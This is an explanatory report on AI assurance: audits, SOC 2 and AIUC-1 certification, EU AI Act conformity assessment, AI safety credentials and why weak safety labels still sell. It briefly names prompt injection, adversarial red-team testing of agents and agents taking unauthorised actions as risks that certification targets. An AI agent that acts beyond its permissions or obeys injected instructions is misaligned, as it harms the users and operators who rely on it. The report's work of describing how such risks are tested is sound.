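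The wording of an auditor's conclusion also depends on how much work the auditor did. Brown explains the two levels in ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "the controls worked effectively". For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything suggesting that the claim was materially wrong. A hasty reader can mistake "we found nothing wrong" for "we found that it works". SOC 2 examinations give reasonable assurance, but many other assurance reports do not.

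Whatever the level, the auditor needs a claim precise enough to check. In Brown's example, an auditor can check whether a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance, but nobody can audit "the system is fair". "The chatbot gives safe advice" is also too vague to audit, but an auditor could check the claim that the chatbot gave a dangerous answer to fewer than one in a thousand of a specific set of questions.

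For the pharmacy manager, a clean Type 2 report would be good evidence that the developer protects customers' questions from strangers, but it would provide little evidence about doses. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover the risks specific to AI agents. This may change somewhat, since KPMG expects forthcoming revisions to the SOC 2 criteria to account for AI.

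### AIUC-1 and the joint offering with the AICPA

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to address risks such as agents taking unauthorised actions and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in AIUC-1, covering six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

An outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, says that the auditor must review the code, settings and logs of the product in use, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can receive a certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests each quarter between the annual audits. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the kinds of harmful output that third parties must test for at least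 every three months, including high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception.

This is much closer to what the pharmacy manager wants to know. If the medicines chatbot qualified as an agent, someone would have tried to make it give dangerous advice, and would try again three months later. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee such testing.

The certification requires testing but no particular result. As CompliancePoint words it, the requirement is to appoint a third party to "evaluate system robustness", with no maximum rate of harmful answers. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, stresses in announcing its own certification that the process involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. That number measures effort, and a buyer would learn more from how many attacks succeeded, how serious they were and what Fieldguide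 fixed. Zeltser adds that documents alone can sometimes satisfy a requirement in the safety and society categories, which depend on judgement, so a buyer should ask which tests support the documents.

Scope is a problem here too. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. Schellman, another AIUC-1 auditor, says that companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, but a vendor that mainly wanted a certificate would have reason to begin with the least risky. The buyer needs to check that the report covers the agent, model version and tools it intends to use.

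Accreditation also means something different in this scheme. In November 2026 Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become a "fully accredited assessor" for AIUC-1. AIUC grants this accreditation and also wrote the standard, whereas ANAB or UKAS would be independent of the standard for which they accredit certifiers. Some auditors have both kinds. Schellman, for example, describes itself as the first ANAB-accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 and the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor.

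AIUC has an unusual number of roles: it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. It describes its business as "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents" in a press release from KPMG, which holds an AIUC-1 certification for one of its own AI products. According to Zeltser, another critic, Zack Korman, argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

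AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. This is a serious argument that few other certifiers could make, but its strength depends on how many certified agents AIUC insures and for how much. If a vendor gets the certificate without buying a policy, AIUC risks only its reputation if the agent fails.

The preparation for the audit is a weaker point. Schellman says the assessment usually takes four to eight weeks and begins with AIUC's staff looking for gaps between the client's practices and the standard and helping the client address them. This probably makes clients safer. But ISO/IEC 42006 bans consulting because an examiner who has helped fix something may be less inclined to find fault with it, and that ban doesn't cover AIUC-1.

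The certification that the AICPA and AIUC launched together in October 2026 combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2 covers the company's safeguards, and AIUC-1 complements it by examining the agent itself, with quarterly retests. A buyer could learn from one exercise whether a supplier protects its data and whether anyone has tried to make its agent misbehave.

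The partnership also gives AIUC-1 the support of an established professional body, which it previously lacked. However, a supplier could still have its data centre and one agent examined and then sell the buyer a different agent. Three months is also a long time when a supplier can change the underlying model overnight. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page selling the audit half of the ordinary AIUC-1 process, says certification helps to demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Whether an agent is safe enough depends on the deployment, because mistakes that are acceptable in an agent that books meeting rooms would be unacceptable in one that advises on medicines.

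### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes some examinations compulsory, but the most important ones are not yet due. The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and biometric identification. The second covers AI that serves as a safety component of products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for both groups, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

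| Duty | Applies from | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Rules for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| The same, for systems on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
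| High-risk duties, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties, Annex I | 2 August 2028 | No |

The Act also requires companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though the Omnibus softened this duty. National market surveillance authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that in practice enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up their authority.

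In December 2026, a supplier of recruitment software need not have completed a conformity assessment, though it may have done one early. If it advertises "AI Act compliant", the claim could be true mainly because few of the Act's duties apply to it yet.

When the duties start, many providers will assess their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in every Annex III category except biometrics follow a procedure called *internal control*, which involves no outside body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the system's design and monitoring match the documentation. The provider then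 signs a declaration of conformity.

The rule is stricter for biometric systems. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the EU recognises as a way to show compliance, or official specifications that serve the same purpose. Otherwise they must use a *notified body*, an assessor that a national authority has designated. For AI in products covered by existing safety laws, the provider follows the procedure in those laws. The Omnibus clarifies that adding an AI safety component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside assessor, so some of these manufacturers will also be able to assess themselves if they apply the right standards.

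Only harmonised standards that the EU has published for the purpose create a legal presumption that a system complies with the EU AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. In July 2026, the European committee was still working on the standards for high-risk AI. Preparing for ISO/IEC 42001 certification may still help a company, because it will already have some of the records and procedures that the Act requires.

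A declaration based on internal control is weaker evidence than an independent test. It is stronger evidence than a badge because the provider makes a formal legal statement about a particular system, keeps documentation that the authorities can demand, and risks penalties if the statement is wrong. A buyer can infer that the provider has accepted responsibility for the system, but not that anyone else has examined it.

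A substantial modification to a system requires a new assessment, unless the system learns after launch and the provider described the change in advance. Many older systems will have no assessment at all. A provider that puts a recruitment tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without one as long as the design does not change significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. In 2029, two similar tools could therefore be on sale legally, one with a declaration of conformity and one without, because they launched on different dates.

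### What the schemes contribute

Auditing an organisation's procedures does some practical good even if nobody tests the model. The company has to make someone responsible for each system, so there is a person to receive complaints about dangerous answers. It also has to keep records, so an investigator can find out after an accident who approved the release and what they knew. Repeat audits give managers a reason to keep following the procedures after the company is first certified. A small company that had none of these things may benefit more from preparing for the audit than from the certificate.

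The schemes can also produce poor results when the criteria are vague. Brown describes the audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, for which the European Commission required reasonable assurance and used ISAE 3000 as its benchmark. The large accounting firms could handle most of the requirements, which were procedural, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were few agreed criteria and each firm had to develop some of its own. Brown concludes that the auditing profession already has suitable rules on evidence and independence, but that there are too few measurable standards for AI behaviour. BABL AI lobbied for this approach, but Brown's account includes the approach's failures as well as its successes.

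All this makes it plausible that certified companies cause fewer accidents, but does not establish that they do. A simple comparison of accident rates could mislead, because careful companies may be the first to seek a certificate and would have had fewer accidents anyway. A fairer test would track companies before and after certification, compare them with similar companies that did not apply, and count harm to users as well as missing paperwork.

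## What do AI safety courses and personal certificates show?

People can hold certificates too. The developer of the medicines chatbot might tell the pharmacy manager that its head of compliance is a "Trusted AI Safety Expert". This is a real credential that anyone can earn by taking a course and passing a multiple-choice exam. The manager could reasonably conclude that the head of compliance has studied AI risk, but not that they have ever tested a chatbot.

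### Four kinds of course

Short awareness courses teach ordinary staff what AI is, where it goes wrong and which rules apply. One of the shortest is a one-hour course from the company Comply-AI, which ZFU lists in the German state register of distance courses as *KI-Zertifikatskurs für Unternehmen und Anwender*. Capgemini Academy's *AI Literacy, the data and AI essentials conform the AI Act* is a one-day classroom course.

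Governance credentials are for the people who set a company's rules on AI, such as lawyers, privacy officers and risk managers. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers one, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). According to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*, the credential assesses knowledge of responsible and ethical AI development, deployment and management.

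Auditor credentials include the AAIA from ISACA, an association for IT auditors, and PECB's Lead Auditor credential for ISO/IEC 42001. Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes a guide to the AIGP, notes that the AAIA focuses on audit work and PECB's credential focuses on a single standard. Someone trained to audit a management system may not know how to test the doses the chatbot gives.

A few courses have "AI safety" in their titles. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that writes security guidance, developed one of them, the *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, with Northeastern University. The head of compliance in the example holds this certificate.

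| Course | Time | Exam | Price | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply-AI | One hour | The company's own | €149 | Basic knowledge of AI and the AI Act |
| Capgemini Academy | One day | 30 multiple-choice questions, 65% to pass | €1,185 | Basic knowledge of data and AI |
| AIGP | At least 30 hours of study recommended | 100 multiple-choice questions, 85 of which count | $799 ($649 for members) | Law, standards and company governance |
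| TAISE | Ten modules, which one reseller teaches in three days | 60 multiple-choice questions, 80% to pass | $795, including the course | Security and governance |

The AIGP price covers only the exam. The AIGP, TAISE and Comply-AI's certificate require no previous experience, and neither the AIGP exam nor the TAISE exam includes practical work. Training Camp, which sells exam preparation, reports that AIGP holders must earn 20 continuing-education credits every two years to keep the credential. CSA lists no renewal requirement for TAISE.

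Non-commercial courses on technical AI safety teach different skills. ARENA, a free programme for people who want to become AI safety research engineers, publishes coding exercises in which learners build a language model and then investigate how it produces its answers. Someone who finishes the exercises has code that an employer can read. But the exercises teach little about the AI Act, so a hospital hiring a compliance officer might do better with an AIGP holder.

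### What "safety" means in each syllabus

The training company InfosecTrain lists four subject areas for the AIGP: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the governance of AI development, and the governance of AI deployment and use. Safety here mostly means legal compliance and orderly management. The awareness courses also emphasize compliance, with some advice on using AI carefully.

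TAISE is mostly about security and governance. Its ten modules cover threats to AI models, cloud security, data protection, risk management and ethics. Only one, "Introduction to AI Security and Safety", has "safety" in its title. The exam has six questions on each module, and a candidate can get 12 of the 60 wrong and still pass. Someone could therefore miss every question on that module and still become a Trusted AI Safety Expert, unless the exam also has a minimum score for each module, which CSA does not mention. The other modules cover topics that many people would call safety, so such a candidate would know something about the subject, but "expert" would overstate their knowledge.

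The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and its resellers describe the level of the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) credential inconsistently. CSA's digital badge gives the level as "Foundational" but credits holders with "advanced knowledge and applied skills". Learning Tree, a reseller, lists its version of the course, *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certification*, as "Intermediate". CSA also tells candidates that the credential confirms they can ensure that AI systems are built and used safely, securely and responsibly, but 60 multiple-choice questions are limited evidence of that ability.

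### What a multiple-choice exam can show

A multiple-choice exam can show that someone knows the vocabulary, the rules and the common ways AI systems fail. Good questions can also test whether they can apply this knowledge. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) states that each question has one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones, and that about 30% of questions relate to case studies. For example, an examiner could describe the medicines chatbot and ask what the developer should do first after a dosing error. Multiple-choice exams are also cheap to run, and the marker's opinion of the candidate cannot affect the score.

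The main weakness of certificate exams is that somebody else has already thought of the answers. A person testing a chatbot has to think of questions that nobody else included, such as one about a toddler's dose of a medicine, and may then have to persuade a manager to postpone the launch. A practical exam could give candidates a chatbot with ten planted faults and count how many they find in an afternoon.

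The pass mark and the number of questions also make a large difference. Suppose every question has four options, and a candidate knows half the answers and guesses the rest. Capgemini Academy's exam requires 20 right answers out of 30, so the candidate must guess at least five of 15 correctly, which has a chance of about 31%. The TAISE exam requires 48 out of 60, so the candidate must guess at least 18 of 30 correctly, which has a chance of about one in 20,000. A TAISE pass is therefore decent evidence that the holder learned most of the course.

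Accreditation can make an exam more trustworthy. Accreditation bodies such as ANAB check certifiers against ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* explains that the association must keep its training and certification departments separate to stay accredited. Its instructors know which topics the exam covers but cannot see the questions. This makes it harder for the association to sell a course that gives people the answers, but it does not add a practical test.

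It is unclear whether the AIGP itself has this accreditation. IAPP's FAQs refer to ANAB's recognition of its certifications in general. Training Camp, a training company, said the AIGP was not yet accredited because the programme was new. *Certified AI Governance Professional*, a guide from another training company, QA, calls it the "world's first accredited AI governance credential". The two companies may have been writing at different times. Employers can check whether ANAB's directory lists the AIGP by name.

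### Does the law require a certificate?

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. From February 2025 it required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. Companies had to decide for themselves what was sufficient, which helped create a market for courses.

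The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) replaced that wording. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They should consider what these people already know, how they will use the AI and whom it will affect. Companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

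Even under the stricter wording, the European Commission told companies in *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, that "there is no need for a certificate." They could keep an internal record of training instead. The Commission also warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Staff who use ChatGPT to write advertisements, for example, should know that it can make things up.

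The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur takes the same position in *AI literacy*, its guidance on the amended law. It says companies need no outside certification, standardised training or dedicated AI officer, and points them to free courses. But it recommends keeping good records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

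If the pharmacy chain's own staff used the chatbot, the chain could ask a pharmacist to show them some of the chatbot's wrong answers, explain when to stop and ask for help, and record who attended. That could help meet the duty as well as a bought course would, and perhaps better, because it would cover the system the staff use.

### How sellers present the duty

Some sellers are candid about this. Provimedia, which sells AI certificates, tells customers in *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* that the law does not require one. NKD Agility's *EU AI Act Article 4* (2026) says the company's training can contribute to a customer's literacy measures but "does not guarantee compliance".

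Others leave more room for misunderstanding. Comply-AI's course title includes the German for "legally compliant under the EU AI Act (Art. 4)". mITSM (2025), a training company, sells a one-day "AI driving licence" that it says helps organisations prove they have met their duty. An ordinary driving licence requires a practical test with an examiner. Steinbeis IFEM (2025) advertised its certification course by warning managers that a lack of training could bring heavy penalties. National authorities were not due to start enforcing the duty until August 2026, and the Commission has said that any penalty must be proportionate. A worried employer could easily read these phrases as claims that the law requires a certificate, although none of them amounts to that.

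In Germany, public subsidies give companies another reason to sell courses. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, describes a fast-growing market of increasingly uneven quality, in which some sellers promote the size of the subsidy more than what people will learn. In June 2026 the government answered questions from the AfD party about press reports of poor courses and suspected fraud. It said it knew of no fraud cases in its scheme for training employees and denied that course approval puts formalities before content (Deutscher Bundestag, *Missbrauch staatlicher Fördermittel bei KI-Weiterbildungen*, 2026). It added that the scheme excludes training that employers must provide by law. A seller would therefore struggle to argue both that the AI Act makes a course compulsory and that this scheme should pay for it.

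Some marketing for AI certificates reads like news. AI CERTs' *Boards Navigate Digital Trust Crisis With AI Audits* warns that critics see "optics, not substance" in many AI assurance programmes, then recommends the company's own AI Engineer certification. AI CERTs' *AI Auditing Rises* warns of superficial certificates, promotes the company's ethics credential and ends with a notice that some of the content may be AI-generated.

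### Rulings on course claims

No regulator or court appears to have ruled on a claim about an AI safety or AI-literacy course. In the closest cases, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) investigated several firms that accredit professional training. None of these cases is about AI, but the claims are similar to those made for AI certificates.

Course Accreditation Ltd offered accreditation "from £20" and called itself "globally recognised" and a "UK-leading body". It also displayed the logos of insurers such as AXA and Hiscox. The firm told the ASA that it had customers in many countries and that the logos were of insurers some customers had bought from, but admitted it had no arrangements with any insurer. The ASA found the claims misleading and told the firm not to repeat them without evidence.

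A second firm, the Centre of CPD Excellence, advertised "independent industry experts" and assessment against "internationally recognised standards". It said its advertising complied with the rules, but the ASA saw no evidence of who the experts were or that the firm had met such standards. When the firm did not assure the ASA that it would change its website, the ASA (2026) added it to a public list of advertisers that break the rules. The ASA also ruled against CPD Standards Office for calling itself the "UK's leading body", according to Mortgage Soup's *ASA upholds complaint over ‘leading body’ claim in CPD accreditation ads*.

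These rulings suggest that an AI course provider in the UK would need documents to support phrases such as "globally recognised". Promises about pay carry a similar risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) describes a series of ASA rulings against training companies that advertised typical earnings. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission brought 12 AI-washing cases between 2024 and August 2025. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), counts seven that involved business opportunities or coaching. Those cases concerned promises of income, not safety.

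### A common baseline, and whether it works

The providers' best argument is that companies are filling a new kind of job with people from very different backgrounds. The Cloud Security Alliance argues in *Back the Future of Trusted AI Leadership*, an appeal for donations to support TAISE, that AI requires "a new kind of professional" with training in governance, risk management and security. A lawyer may never have heard of prompt injection, and an engineer may not know which uses of AI the law treats as high-risk. If both have passed the same exam, they at least share a vocabulary, and their employer knows roughly what it can leave out of their initial training.

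*Going pro?*, a discussion paper by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance and related fields. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each and about who should certify people. Some also doubted that certification would make the work consistent enough to be more effective. The paper recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, because assurance in finance requires different skills from assurance in social media. Separate tracks would suit employers better than one exam for everyone, and they fit badly with a general title such as "AI safety expert".

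It is harder to tell whether people with these credentials do better safety work. On its sales page for TAISE, CSA cites an industry award, its partnership with a university and its own experience, none of which measures what certificate holders do afterwards. The German government told parliament that it had no data on how AI training affects people's jobs, pay or productivity, because its statistics do not separate AI courses from others.

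Researchers could test this directly by recruiting, say, 200 people who want to take a course and randomly choosing who takes it now and who waits, so that neither group is likely to be much keener or more experienced. Six months after the course, everyone would examine the same AI system, in which the researchers had planted faults. Markers who did not know who had taken the course would count the faults found, the false alarms and the fixes that worked. Another group could spend the same number of hours practising on real systems, without lectures, to test whether the course is the best use of the time. If the people with the highest exam scores also found the most faults, employers would have good reason to accept a multiple-choice exam as a cheaper substitute for a practical one.

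## Why can a safety label sell without the work behind it?

Buyers of AI safety work have to judge it by what they can see, and most of what matters stays hidden even after they have paid. They can rarely test an examiner by planting faults in a system and counting how many the examiner finds.

Suppose the pharmacy chain can choose between two medicines chatbots. One gives a dangerous answer about once in 100,000 questions, because its developer tested it thoroughly. The other does so once in 10,000. The chain's customers ask 2,000 questions a year. The safer chatbot has a 98% chance of getting through the year without a dangerous answer and the other has an 82% chance, so the manager can learn very little from a year without one. Even after a dangerous answer, the manager may not learn much more, because a customer who takes too much of a medicine and feels worse may blame the illness.

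Economists use the term *credence good* for something whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is one example, since most drivers have to trust that their car needed the new part. AI safety work is another. A manager buying a chatbot cannot tell how dangerous it is or how thoroughly an examiner tested it. An examiner who searched for problems for a month and found none can issue the same one-page certificate as one who searched for an hour.

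In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. His example was used cars, where the seller knows which cars are bad (the "lemons") and the buyer does not. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose a well-tested chatbot costs £40,000 to supply and is worth £60,000 to the pharmacy chain, while a poorly tested one costs £5,000 and is worth £10,000. If half the chatbots on sale are well tested and the chain cannot tell which, it will pay at most the average value, £35,000. Careful developers lose money at that price and leave. The chain then realises that only poorly tested chatbots remain and pays £10,000. Nobody sells the well-tested chatbot, even though it is worth more to the chain than it costs to supply. Cau (2026), in *New paper in ACM Computer-Human Interaction (CHI) 2026*, reports that researchers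 have begun to study AI markets in this way.

One remedy is for someone competent to examine the chatbots and certify the ones that pass, so that buyers pay more for those. This only helps if poorly tested chatbots usually fail the examination.

### How lenient examiners win business

Under the *client-pays model*, the developer chooses and pays the examiner. It can ask other developers which examiners are quick, cheap and likely to pass it. A pharmacy manager buying the product would prefer a strict examiner but has no say in the choice.

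An examiner in this position can become lenient without taking a bribe. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that an audit firm can win business by building a reputation for leniency, and can undercut its rivals because skipping tests saves money. The paper cites psychological research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

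The model does much less harm when the client wants to know the answer. A bank that hires a red-teaming firm to find holes in its own chatbot has good reason to choose the firm that finds the most. The problem arises when the client has already decided what the report should conclude, because it plans to show it to someone else.

### How much a certificate tells a buyer

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the examiner's strictness and on who applies. Let *p* be the share of all firms that are careful. Let *q* be the share of careful firms that apply for the certificate and *r* the share of careless firms that apply. Finally, let *a* be the pass rate of careful applicants and *b* the pass rate of careless ones. The chance that a certified firm is careful is then

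*pqa* / (*pqa* + (1 − *p*)*rb*)

The numerator is the share of all firms that are careful and certified. The denominator is that share plus the share that are careless and certified. The table shows the formula's results for 2,000 imaginary firms. Half of them are careful, and 95% of careful applicants pass in every case.

| Who applies | Careless applicants who pass | Careful firms certified | Careless firms certified | Chance that a certified firm is careful |
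|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| Everyone | 90% | 950 | 900 | 51% |
| 30% of careful firms, 60% of careless firms | 90% | 285 | 540 | 35% |
| 30% of careful firms, 60% of careless firms | 10% | 285 | 60 | 83% |

A buyer who picks a firm at random has a 50% chance of getting a careful one. Choosing a firm certified by a strict examiner raises that chance to 90%, but a lenient examiner's certificate raises it only to 51%, which is hardly worth the fee. If the examiner is lenient and careless firms are twice as likely as careful ones to apply, 35% of certified firms are careful, compared with 61% of uncertified firms, so the pharmacy manager would do better to avoid certified suppliers.

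The last row shows that a strict examiner can make up for a bad mix of applicants. In general, a certificate is evidence that a firm is careful only if *qa* is greater than *rb*, meaning that careful firms are more likely than careless ones to get one.

Careless firms might well apply more often because they have more to gain from a label, whereas firms that customers already trust may not need one. Economists call this *adverse selection*. It is also plausible that careful firms apply more often, since they already have the records an auditor will ask for and can apply more cheaply. The formula does not show which effect is larger. It also leaves out the possibility that some careless firms may improve in order to pass.

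### Online trust seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations that certified their privacy practices. TRUSTe was the best known of these organisations. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings for about half a million of the web's most popular sites.

The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman therefore had information about the sites that neither their visitors nor TRUSTe normally had.

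| | Sites rated | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |

Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. A test sign-up at one certified site led to 485 emails a week from a wide range of senders. Popular or complicated sites might be more likely both to seek seals and to fail automated tests, so Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, then compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker in that last comparison but remained.

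TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their own descriptions of what they did. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study and called its own process rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before receiving the seal. According to Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006), TRUSTe also called the study's method false and said that many of the worst offenders were no longer members.

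Some of this reply is fair. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and did not restrict downloads or the number of emails, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. On the rules, he answers that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Because of this same expectations gap, the study is better evidence of what the seal was worth to visitors than of whether TRUSTe followed its own rules.

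The 12% failure rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If TRUSTe had been as strict as the strict examiner in the table, its 88% pass rate would mean that only about 8% of applicants were careless. The changes TRUSTe required are a better defence, because a scheme that improves its members does some good even if its seal is a poor guide to which sites to trust. However, TRUSTe did not say how large those changes were. The US Federal Trade Commission later brought a case against it.

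A competing seal, BBBOnLine's, had stricter entry requirements, including membership of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaint record. Only three of its 287 rated sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy. Edelman concludes that this seal had some value, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The advantage was not statistically significant, and among complicated sites the estimate suggested a disadvantage, which was not significant either.

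### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Edelman's comparison cannot show what would have happened if someone else had paid the certifiers. Duflo and colleagues tested such a change with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor each year who would measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

Plants, auditors and the regulator told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the scheme already had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their approval every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common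 kind in the sample. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran for two years, and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
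- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants that had kept the old system, to check how honest its audits were. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than an implausibly clean result. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

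Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants where they had the new terms. Changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked was therefore enough to make their reports more honest, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants on the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

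The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they support one another. Without checks, for example, an auditor could pocket the higher pay, and checks alone would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditors. They also found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

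### How people respond to AI labels

A weak label can sell only if buyers respond to it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), 302 people in Switzerland rated their trust in imaginary AI systems from 0 to 100. They then learned about a real Swiss label for digital services and rated the same systems again, this time imagining that the systems had the label.

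| | Trust before | Trust after | Willingness to use before | Willingness to use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes (such as medical diagnosis) | 49.4 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes (such as music suggestions) | 66.7 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 76.2 |

These increases are modest but clear, and 81% of the participants said they would rather use an AI system with a label. The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability (mostly keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users. In 12 separate interviews, people noticed that the criteria did not cover how often an AI system was right. Some feared that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". They also wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company, which is impossible when the company pays for its own audit.

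Everyone in the survey saw the label between the two ratings, so some may have raised their scores because they guessed that the researchers expected it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw a label. In all three of its experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people, the label raised both trust and the intention to use the system. In the largest, the label's effect was about the same for high and low stakes.

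The second experiment compared a plain label with a longer one that listed the European Union's seven principles for trustworthy AI. People trusted the system more with the longer label. But the extra text included no results, so a seller could get the same effect by adding words to a badge.

In the third experiment, people who had just seen a labelled system rated the competence of a different, unlabelled one at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among people who had seen no label. A careful developer that does not buy a certificate could therefore lose customers when its competitors buy one, even if the certificate means little. The experiment's descriptions of unlabelled systems stated that they had no label. Sellers in real markets do not announce this, so the effect may be smaller there.

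Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 participants fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels, whose red, yellow or green lights were assigned at random. Participants were told that the colours showed how far each product met the European principles, but not what the thresholds were or how seven principles had been combined into one colour. They still trusted the greener products more and said they would pay more for them. They rated products with no label about the same as those with a yellow one. If real buyers do the same, the maker of a poor product has a reason to avoid a graded label and let people assume the product is average.

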